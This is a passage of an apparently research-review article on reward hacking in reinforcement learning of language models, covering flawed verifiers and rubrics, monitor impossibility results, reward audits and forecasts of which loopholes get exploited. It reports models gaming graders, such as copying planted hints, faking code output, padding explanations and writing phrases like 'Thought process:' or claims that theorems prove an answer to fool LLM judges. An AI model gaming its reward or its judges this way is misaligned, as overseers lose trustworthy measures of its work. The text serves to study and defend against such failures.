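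The verifier and its rewards are the same under replicator dynamics and plain gradient ascent, so any difference in whether accepted errors take over, die out or persist comes from the learning rule. Replicator dynamics are safer when flawed answers start out more common than right ones, but worse when right answers start out more common, because they preserve errors that plain gradient ascent would have eliminated.

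Most policies share parameters across answers. Moya and colleagues trained a simple policy of this kind from three starting points. When the flawed share started at 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% correctness fell throughout. The flawed share grew even from 30%, so the boundary for this policy is below one half.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a string of digits by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers to new prompts passed, but only 2.2% were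 right. The model could do the task, since 95.2% of its answers were right when the researchers added true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers and a correction based on them. The result shows that an accepted error can displace nearly all right answers, but because the researchers planted the shortcut in every prompt, it doesn't show how often this happens with errors that arise naturally.

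### Why hard problems favour shortcuts

Right answers and flawed answers that pass earn the same reward, but an honest attempt at a right answer can fail. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and a shortcut always passes, the honest approach earns 0.2 on average and the shortcut earns 1. The shortcut then spreads even under replicator dynamics, unless honest attempts improve quickly. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, the shortcut's advantage falls from 0.8 to 0.05, and it spreads at a sixteenth of the speed. Flawed answers that pass should therefore be most common on problems that are hard for the model.

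Helff and colleagues found this pattern when they asked models to infer a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains. They gave each model 1,000 problems across four levels of difficulty. Any correct rule must label the trains correctly, but a list of the eastbound trains also passes a test that checks only the labels. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed this test but failed after they renamed the trains. Some shortcuts were plain lists, while others had the form of a rule but only named one particular car from each train.

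GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest problems and on none of the 250 easiest. GPT-5, which solved far more of the hard problems, took it on only 4 of all 1,000 problems. Giving GPT-5 mini more computation for reasoning raised the number of problems on which it took the shortcut from 0 to 32 and then to more than 80, so models don't necessarily use extra reasoning to solve problems honestly.

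Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with automatically checked rewards, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models took none. That comparison is weak because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models with such training also took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, a later version with more of this training, took 13.

Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. In the copy whose verifier checked only labels, the reward and the score on renamed trains rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum reward of 10. The verifier's fault was an omission, because it checked the labels correctly.

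### Why the error rate is a poor forecast

If a verifier's errors are random, it is roughly true that the fewer wrong answers it accepts, the less damage it does. Rad and colleagues define an index *J* as the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If errors are random and *J* is above zero, wrong answers receive less reward on average than right ones and eventually disappear. At *J* = 0.5, this takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect verifier.

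A verifier's average rejection rate doesn't show whether it always accepts a particular wrong answer, which is what matters when the verifier omits a check. It may reject 99% of wrong answers but accept one flawed answer every time. The reward then gives the learner no reason to prefer the right answer, because the verifier accepts both equally often.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers can be checked exactly. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect verifier and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved in one attempt after training.

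| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did much less harm than accepting every answer that contained a certain word, because a model can learn to write the word but can't learn to trigger a random error.

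The two words had very different effects because of what the models wrote with them. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. The "Certainly" error mainly stopped further learning, because once nearly every answer passed, the rewards no longer differed enough to learn from. With "python", the models wrote code and made up its output, and the error trained them to do this instead of the arithmetic.

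To measure this, the researchers took the answers containing a phrase and calculated how far their true rewards lay above the average for the same question, in standard deviations. They call the mean of these values the phrase's conditional advantage. They then made 51 three-word phrases into triggers, one per training run. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase that guarantees acceptance | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
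|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The first phrase led the model to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. The second had almost the same conditional advantage but did no visible harm, because it was rarer at the start and became rarer still as the model learned to do the arithmetic. Phrases that went with right answers spread even if they were fairly rare, and learning then levelled off. When training started from a version of Qwen that never wrote "python", the "python" error had no effect.

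A further test shows directly that a verifier's error rate can mislead. When the verifier accepted numbers close to the right one, above or below it, learning levelled off. Accepting near misses on only one side halved this range and let through fewer wrong answers at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that near misses on one side push the model towards answers that are consistently too high or too low.

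How reliably an error earns a reward also matters. When the verifier accepted wrong "python" answers only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Occasional access to a perfect verifier helped less. Using one on every tenth step fixed the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one on every second step, and in most cases the models kept writing the word.

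The design gives good evidence about causes because each run differed in only one respect, but the errors are artificial. Most are the kind of misjudgement a language model grader might make, whereas accepting near misses resembles an omission.

### Incomplete rubrics and faulty graders

With rubrics, omissions and misjudgements usually occur together. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weight of the wanted features present plus the weight of the unwanted features absent, divided by the total weight. During training, either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which features were present. A panel of three leading models from different companies later checked those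 decisions.

To measure misjudgement, the researchers took the points that the grader had begun to award since the previous check and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Typical mistakes were giving a full point for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim that the answer only implied. On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

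A better grader therefore solved much of the first problem, which exposed the second. When the judges used the rubrics, they preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

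The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list things to include. Such items carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics the researchers examined, while checks for false or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Suppose a rubric lists nine facts to mention and has one item against false statements, each worth one point. A short answer with three of the facts and no errors scores (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4. A long answer with seven of the facts and five false statements scores 0.7, and more false statements would not lower its score. The long answer deserves all the points it gets, so the fault is in what the rubric leaves out.

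During training, the share of inclusion items that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these figures show a correlation and that they ran each configuration only once. They didn't train on rubrics that penalised errors more heavily, which would have been the direct test. In addition, the judges were language models, whose ratings of overall quality may differ from a doctor's.

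An incomplete rubric is much better than a reversed one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which rubrics that rewarded the opposite of what the trainers wanted lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving items out lowered them gradually.

### Accepted errors that do little harm

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies finds that the harm from an accepted error depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce it than on how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final result if training time is limited or a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Errors that the policy can trigger at will lead to stagnation or collapse. In one study, a grader accepted answers that only started as if they were about to reason, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, half of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into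 empty replies that the grader accepted.

The survey's main example of a harmless omission is Zhang's comparison of small and large test suites. The smaller suite inflated the reward but left performance on new exercises almost unchanged. The share of accepted errors was near its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none showed signs of deliberate exploitation. Two other small models gave similar results.

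A likely reason the train lists spread while Zhang's errors didn't is that a list of trains passes on every problem, so rewarding a list on one problem makes lists more common on all the others. A wrong program that passes three weak tests usually works for only one exercise, and learning to write it doesn't help with the next. The length of training doesn't explain the difference, since the lists started spreading rapidly after about 250 steps. Zhang's models were also smaller than the one in the train experiment, and a larger model may be better at finding a shortcut that works on every problem.

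The evidence may not carry over to the systems people now use most. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. For software agents that work through many steps, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the tests but no studies of what happens when a model trains on those tests.

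## Auditing the signal before training

Accepted errors can spread while the reward rises, so trainers would like to find faults in the feedback before training on it. They can use the feedback alone to measure how often answers tie and to check whether going in circles earns more reward than finishing, but Moya and colleagues proved that they can't use it alone to tell whether an accepted answer is right.

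### What the feedback can't reveal

Suppose two customers set exercise 58 from HumanEval with the same tests. One wants the common elements of two lists in sorted order, and the other doesn't care about the order. ChatGPT's answer returns the right elements out of order, so it is correct only for the second customer. A model that trains on those tests gets the same rewards in both cases, so nobody could tell from the training record which customer had set the exercise.

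Moya and colleagues prove three results of this kind. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that the monitor has a record of every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters and gradients.

Proposition 4.1 shows that a monitor that reads only the training record cannot reliably detect whether any accepted answers are wrong. Two training runs can have the same starting policy and random choices but different standards of correctness, with every accepted answer right under one standard and some wrong under the other. No training step uses the standard, so at every step both runs draw the same prompt, produce the same answer, receive the same verdict and make the same update. Because the two records are identical, a deterministic monitor raises an alarm in both runs or in neither, and is wrong in one of them. If the monitor makes random choices, its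 detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Proposition 4.2 is about finding the wrong answers when trainers already know that some exist. If a standard makes some accepted answers right and others wrong, reversing the label of every accepted answer gives a second standard that fits the same record. Because the record is the same, the monitor makes the same guess about each answer under both standards, and that guess is right under one and wrong under the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

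Proposition 4.3 uses the same reversal to show that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones. An update that makes wrong answers rarer under one standard makes right answers rarer under the reversed one. This limit applies to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't remove it.

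A monitor can still succeed in a particular case if it has other knowledge. A programmer can spot the fault in the answer to exercise 58 only because they know the list has to be sorted. Helff and colleagues' test with renamed trains relied on knowing that a real rule doesn't depend on a train's name. An audit needs outside information of this kind, which can come from knowledge of the task, trusted examples or a more reliable judge.

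### What a few trusted labels add

A trusted label records whether an accepted answer is correct. A small number of labels is enough to measure common errors. If 60 randomly chosen accepted answers all turn out to be correct, trainers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. But if one accepted answer in 1,000 has a particular flaw, a sample of 60 has a 94% chance of missing it, and training may later make the flaw common.

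In Moya and colleagues' experiment with strings of digits, labelling a quarter of the accepted answers during training was enough to keep copied hints from taking over. That took 72 labels per run. Labelling every accepted answer took about 293 and raised the final share of right answers by only two percentage points. One probable reason is that most errors took the same form, copying the hint, so correcting one copied answer made the others less likely too.

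Those labels also always covered the model's latest answers. In a simulation with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues instead chose the labelled answers before training and never changed them. When the labelled answers included only a small fraction of the errors, wrong answers remained common. Labels collected in advance can therefore expose a fault, but they may not cover the answers that become more likely during training.

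### Comparing a reward with undisputed preferences

Some outside information is almost free, because people agree about many simple cases. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, drew up eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault:

- It rewards a way of acting, such as staying in the centre of the lane, without a guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged.
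- It ranks two outcomes in an order that people would agree is wrong.
- It tolerates more risk than people would.
- It encourages a loophole that a trained policy has found.

The other four are warning signs. The reward may omit something that matters or count the same thing twice, its designers may have tuned it by trial and error, or they may have described the task incompletely.

The reward functions in 13 of the 19 publications clearly rewarded particular ways of acting. For nine publications, Knox and colleagues could compare the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of those nine, the car that crashes received the higher total.

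The risk check measures how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. With those values, driving breaks even at one crash in every six trips, since five successes earn 50. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimates, even the most cautious of the nine published rewards would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

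Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of behaviours, and a program ranks the same pairs by total reward. If the rankings agree on *P* pairs and disagree on *Q*, while *X*₀ pairs tie only under the reward and *Y*₀ tie only for the person, the coefficient is

σ = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀)).

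The coefficient σ runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In the driving example, a car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. A person would probably choose the parked car. If the person and the reward agree on the other five pairs among the four options, σ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, σ equals 1 minus twice the selection error, and the selection error here is 1/6.

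In one study, 11 people who had worked on or studied reinforcement learning chose between two reward functions for a small grid game. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The preferences used to compute the coefficient came from the game's own performance measure, so they contained no human mistakes.

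The coefficient can miss faults if the ranked behaviours are too similar or too few. In the grid game, coefficients from 12 varied behaviours closely matched those from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a set of 400 preferences in a racing game and found that the coefficient predicted success reliably only above a certain number of preferences. The study's own design runs had collected at most 40 preferences.

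### Distance from the true reward

If researchers know the true reward function, as in a simulation, they can measure how far another one is from it, but comparing their values directly doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes the values without changing which policy is best. A reward function with tiny values is also numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

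*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that avoids this problem. The calculation first adjusts both rewards to remove differences that can't affect how they rank policies, such as potential-based rewards that cancel around a loop. It then divides each reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

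A small STARC distance also limits the harm from training on the wrong reward. Let J₁ be a policy's true average total, J₂ its average total under the training reward, and *d* the distance between the two rewards. If J₂(π₂) is at least as high as J₂(π₁), then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ *U* · (max J₁ − min J₁) · *d*,

where *U* is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the distance is large, there is some change of policy that the training reward favours and that does substantial harm, though a particular training run may never make that change.

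An earlier distance, EPIC, has a weaker guarantee. It also removes potential-based differences, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over randomly drawn moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's rules, so it includes moves that can never happen. If two rewards agree on large values for impossible moves, the distance between them can be small even though they disagree about every possible move. EPIC limits the loss relative to the overall size of the true reward, but that size can be far larger than the difference between the best and worst policies.

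Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. For a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward equivalent to the true one, which should have been 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a trainer couldn't have used them to decide whether a reward was close enough.

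Most trainers don't have the true reward, so they test a reward model on labelled answers. Skalse and colleagues object that a good result covers only answers like those in the test set, while training moves the policy towards other answers. Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the data. For any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which training can still end in a bad policy, and penalising drift from the starting policy doesn't remove the problem.

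In a small example, half of a policy's answers are good and worth 0.8, one in 1,000 is worthless, and the rest are poor and worth 0.2. A reward model scores the good and poor answers correctly but gives the worthless ones a score of 1. Its average error on the policy's answers is 0.001, and it ranks 99.6% of pairs of different worth correctly. Yet the policy that maximises this reward gives only worthless answers. If a penalty for drifting from the original policy is subtracted from the reward, the policy that maximises the result gives worthless answers 10% of the time at a penalty strength of 0.05 and 98% of the time at 0.02.

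### An experiment with an exact reference

For code, a static audit checks a test suite before training by running known wrong programs through it or comparing its verdicts with those of a larger suite. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports Zhang's finding that such an audit predicts how much reward wrong programs will collect. The audit doesn't measure harm to the policy, which was negligible in Zhang's training runs.

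To connect an audit with the harm, Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can compute the true quality of every answer. A model has to explain a decision by an access gate, which allows or blocks actions by software. It receives the gate's rules, one case and the decision. Each case has ten facts, such as the user's role and whether a message contains credentials. There are 124,416 possible cases, so the program can check them all and find the smallest sets of facts that force the decision.

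An explanation's true score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited facts that belong to such a set, and recall is the largest share of any one such set that the explanation cites. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision. One explanation cited eight facts, of which three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 0.55. A check that tests only whether the cited facts are sufficient to force the decision gave this explanation the maximum score, as it would for any explanation that cites every fact.

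Before training, the researchers wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 cases, including correct ones, padded ones and ones with no reasons. They then measured each check's selection error, which is how often it picks the worse of two explanations that differ in true quality. The error was 0.504, about chance, for a check that looked only at the decision, and 0.208 for the sufficiency check. They later repeated the audit on the gates used in training, which gave the figures below. A positive average gap means the check scores explanations above their true score, on average. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731. Where there are two final scores, they come from separate runs.

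| Check used as the reward | Selection error | Average gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language model finds the cited facts | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
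| One rule missing from the gate | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats three related facts as one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |

In the first sufficiency run, the true score on new cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the same explanations scored 0.940 on the sufficiency check. The model had learned to pad its explanations with facts, citing about 7.5 in each by the end. The explanations did not get longer, so tracking their length would not have revealed the change.

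The decision-only check had the highest selection error but did less harm than the sufficiency check. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply the selection error by the share of steps on which rewards differ. On their original runs, the loss relative to exact training was about 1.81 times this product for checks with a positive gap and 0.77 for those with a negative gap. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 0.207, close to the actual loss of 0.204, but they fitted it after seeing the results.

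### What replicated

The researchers then rewrote the training program, varied the model and settings, and wrote down predictions before each new set of runs. The sufficiency check lowered true quality in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them the drop was more than twice the standard error. As predicted, the recall-only check also caused padding, and it lowered the true score by 0.122. An outdated gate and grouped facts still did almost no harm.

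The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency check caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but losses in the new runs were between 0.017 and 0.096. The formula had predicted losses of 0.311 for the first new sufficiency run and 0.389 for the decision-only check, but the actual losses were 0.084 and 0.033. Checks with a positive gap again did more damage for a given selection error, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 was uncertain, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

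Arunkumar and colleagues also tested several explanations for the smaller losses. Matching the number of trainable parameters, using lower-precision model weights and training a weak model for longer each failed to reproduce the original damage. They correctly predicted that better initial training would make one model, Phi-3.5-mini, more vulnerable, and its loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087. Of the predictions they scored, nine held, six failed and one held only within the margin of error. Some of these predictions came from rival explanations, so they couldn't all have held.

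This is good evidence that a ranking audit can identify a dangerous check, but not that it can predict how much harm the check will do. All the models had about 4 billion parameters, and the main task was artificial. On 14 real access policies, the audit gave selection errors similar to those on the main task (0.488 for decision-only checks and 0.165 for sufficiency), but the untrained model already explained those policies so well that training had little effect under any reward.

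### Correct rankings can still mislead

A ranking audit compares the reward with true quality, while fitness-distance correlation (FDC) compares it with distance from the intended behaviour. The customer-service program with four habits shows how much the two can differ. If the trap's scores are the true worth of each combination, full service is worth 4, the plain reply 3 and everything else 2 or less. Of the 120 pairs of combinations, 93 differ in worth.

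| Training reward | Selection error | FDC from full service | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worth | 0 | +0.34 | Full service |
| True worth, but 5 for the plain reply | 1.1% | +0.46 | Plain reply |
| 1 for full service, 0 for the rest | 41.9% | −0.52 | Full service |

A reward equal to true worth ranks every pair of behaviours correctly, with a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 1 and a STARC distance of 0. Yet a search that changes one habit at a time ends at the plain reply from most starting points. Ranking audits miss misleading paths because they do not check which behaviours the learner can reach from its current behaviour.

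Giving the plain reply 5 points creates a misplaced optimum but reverses only one pair in 93, so a small sample would probably not include a reversed pair. FDC is clearly positive in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

The pass/fail reward has a high selection error because it ties 78 pairs, each counted as half an error. But it rewards only full service, so a policy that already gives full service occasionally can learn it without being misled. The decision-only check in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment also produces many ties, but it ties good explanations with bad ones. To tell these cases apart, trainers have to look at which behaviours tie for the highest reward.

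### A proposed audit

The following procedure combines the two kinds of audit. It is a proposal, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

1. **Check the obvious cases.** Write down a few dozen pairs of behaviours whose order nobody disputes. Include doing nothing, padding, repeating a step and hiding a failure. This needs knowledge of the task but no model. Correct any reward that gets a pair wrong before going further.
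2. **Measure selection error with trusted labels.** Compare answers from the starting policy with each other and with deliberately flawed ones, and have a judge assess them who can see what the ordinary evaluator can't. About 250 independent pairs are enough to estimate a selection error near 20% to within five percentage points. Record whether the reward tends to be too high or too low.
3. **Inspect the highest scores separately.** Average error says little about a rare flaw. Finding one that affects 1% of accepted answers takes 299 random labels for a 95% chance of success, and one that affects 0.1% takes 2,995. Searching for high-scoring answers and labelling those first may find the flaw with fewer labels, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the reward is safe.
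4. **Check the path.** Collect several different examples of the intended behaviour and score versions with some parts missing. With four habits, there are only 16 combinations. With twenty there are more than a million, so trainers would have to sample them or follow a few routes from the starting behaviour. Calculate FDC from the intended examples, but also look for drops in reward along each route, since the correlation can hide them. This step needs trusted examples but no further labels, because it examines the reward itself.
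5. **Run a short pilot.** Sample several hundred answers from the starting policy and count how often it already produces the whole intended behaviour. If it does so regularly, a drop in reward along the route matters less. Then train for a few steps and record how often all the answers in a group get the same reward.

The remedy depends on which step fails. If the reward ranks a flawed behaviour as high as the intended one, the trainers need to add information to the reward. If the ranking is right but every route to the intended behaviour passes through lower rewards, they can start from demonstrations or explore more widely. If the answers in most groups tie, they need harder tasks or a more detailed score. They should repeat steps 2 to 4 on fresh answers during training, because the policy may begin to produce behaviours missing from the original sample.

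## Forecasting which unintended behaviour the learner will reach

An audit can show that a reward accepts a flawed behaviour, but the flaw affects training only if the learner finds it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems whose checking programs contain 26 kinds of deliberate loophole. EleutherAI put hints in the problem descriptions and tried many versions of reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to use the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for them.

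Models can respond differently to the same loopholes. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. Selection error would be the same for both models, because it depends on which behaviours the signal scores higher, not on which ones the learner will produce.

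The starting policy matters even if every reward is right. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mediocre answer can stall training for an arbitrarily long time if the policy initially gives it more often than the best answer. Suppose a policy gives the best answer (worth 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre answer (worth 0.6) 30% of the time, and answers worth 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.19. With one adjustable number per answer, as in the coding example, the push is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.19) = 0.123 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.0081 for the best one, about a fifteenfold difference.

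### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use similar reasoning in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to forecast which flaw a policy will exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept an answer consisting only of "{" or "Thought process:". A pattern's exposure is the rate at which the starting policy writes it, multiplied by its false-positive rate (how often the judge accepts it as correct). Multiplying exposure by 256, the number of answers sampled at each training step, gives the expected number of rewarded uses per step.

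Two of their runs, both with the same judge, show why the forecast needs both factors.

| Run | Pattern | Starting rate | False-positive rate | Rewarded uses per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Says that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| B | Says that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
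| B | Imitates a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.0213 × 0.61 × 256 = 3.33. In run A, the policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim first, although the judge accepted the other pattern more often. In run B, it exploited the claim about theorems first, although it initially imitated system messages more often.

Without intervention, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied. To make the patterns more common, they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each pattern. By rotating each pattern through these percentages across three starting policies, they changed how often the policy wrote it without changing how often a judge accepted it.

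A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in only 6, and the highest starting rate in only 2. In 5 of those 12 runs, it ranked first on neither the false-positive rate nor the starting rate.

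Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate when the task is to separate all exploited patterns from all the others. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, with ties counting one half, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while another with 93.3% was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the other on 13%.

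Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. They used exposure to predict which pattern would be exploited first, and were correct in all six runs with two seeded patterns, including runs A and B, and in three of the four runs in which a rule blocked one pattern. They estimated that exploitation would begin at about 280 steps divided by the exposure, which gives about step 82 for run A. It began at step 60, within the predicted range of 44 to 153. The ranges are wide, but all nine correctly predicted patterns began to spread within theirs.

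This is good evidence that exposure determines which known flaw a policy exploits first, though it comes from one small model and a few starting policies with seeded patterns. The judges also made outright errors, since "{" is not a correct answer to any of the problems, so the result is evidence about how learners find flaws and not about accurate but partial feedback in particular. If a test suite omits a check, it accepts the same flawed program every time, so exposure would depend only on how often the policy writes that program. The experiment didn't test this case.

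Exposure also does not predict where training ends. In run A, the "advanced algorithms" claim remained dominant, but in a repeat with another random seed, the claim about theorems began to spread 20 steps later and had replaced it by step 300. Once the first pattern fills most of the sampled answers, the average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still writes it occasionally. In run A, the claim about theorems had already disappeared from the policy's answers.

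### Rare words with a hidden reward

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) studies the effect of the starting rate using an easily detected flaw. The company asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. It repeated the experiment with different words, training for 100 steps each time.

| Hidden word | Stories containing it at the start | Steps until half contained it |
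|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

At step 100, 47.7% of stories contained "Tuesday", and the share was still climbing. Training can reinforce a word only after the model writes a story containing it. With 128 stories per step, the model would at first write about two with "midnight" at each step but only one with "Tuesday" every five steps.

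Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe. The experiment supports the weaker claim that a word found in fewer than 1% of stories can still take over. The starting rates are also rough. They are all multiples of 1/640, so the rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found a similar delay with mathematics problems that contained hints to the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to exploit direct hints within a few training steps, but took longer to exploit hints that required one, two or three reasoning steps to work out. The reward ended close to its maximum in every case.

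### Why difficulty changes the outcome

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, but not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, seven had exploitation on the hard set alone, and the other five had none on either set.

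The weighting of rewards offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

The factor 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems, which gives weights of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems, which gives weights of 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

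Many exploits also offered no advantage on easy problems. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns less than the average answer if the judge accepts 65% of all answers. Lyu and colleagues account for this with a second score,

starting rate × (*FPR* − *q*₀) / √(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)),

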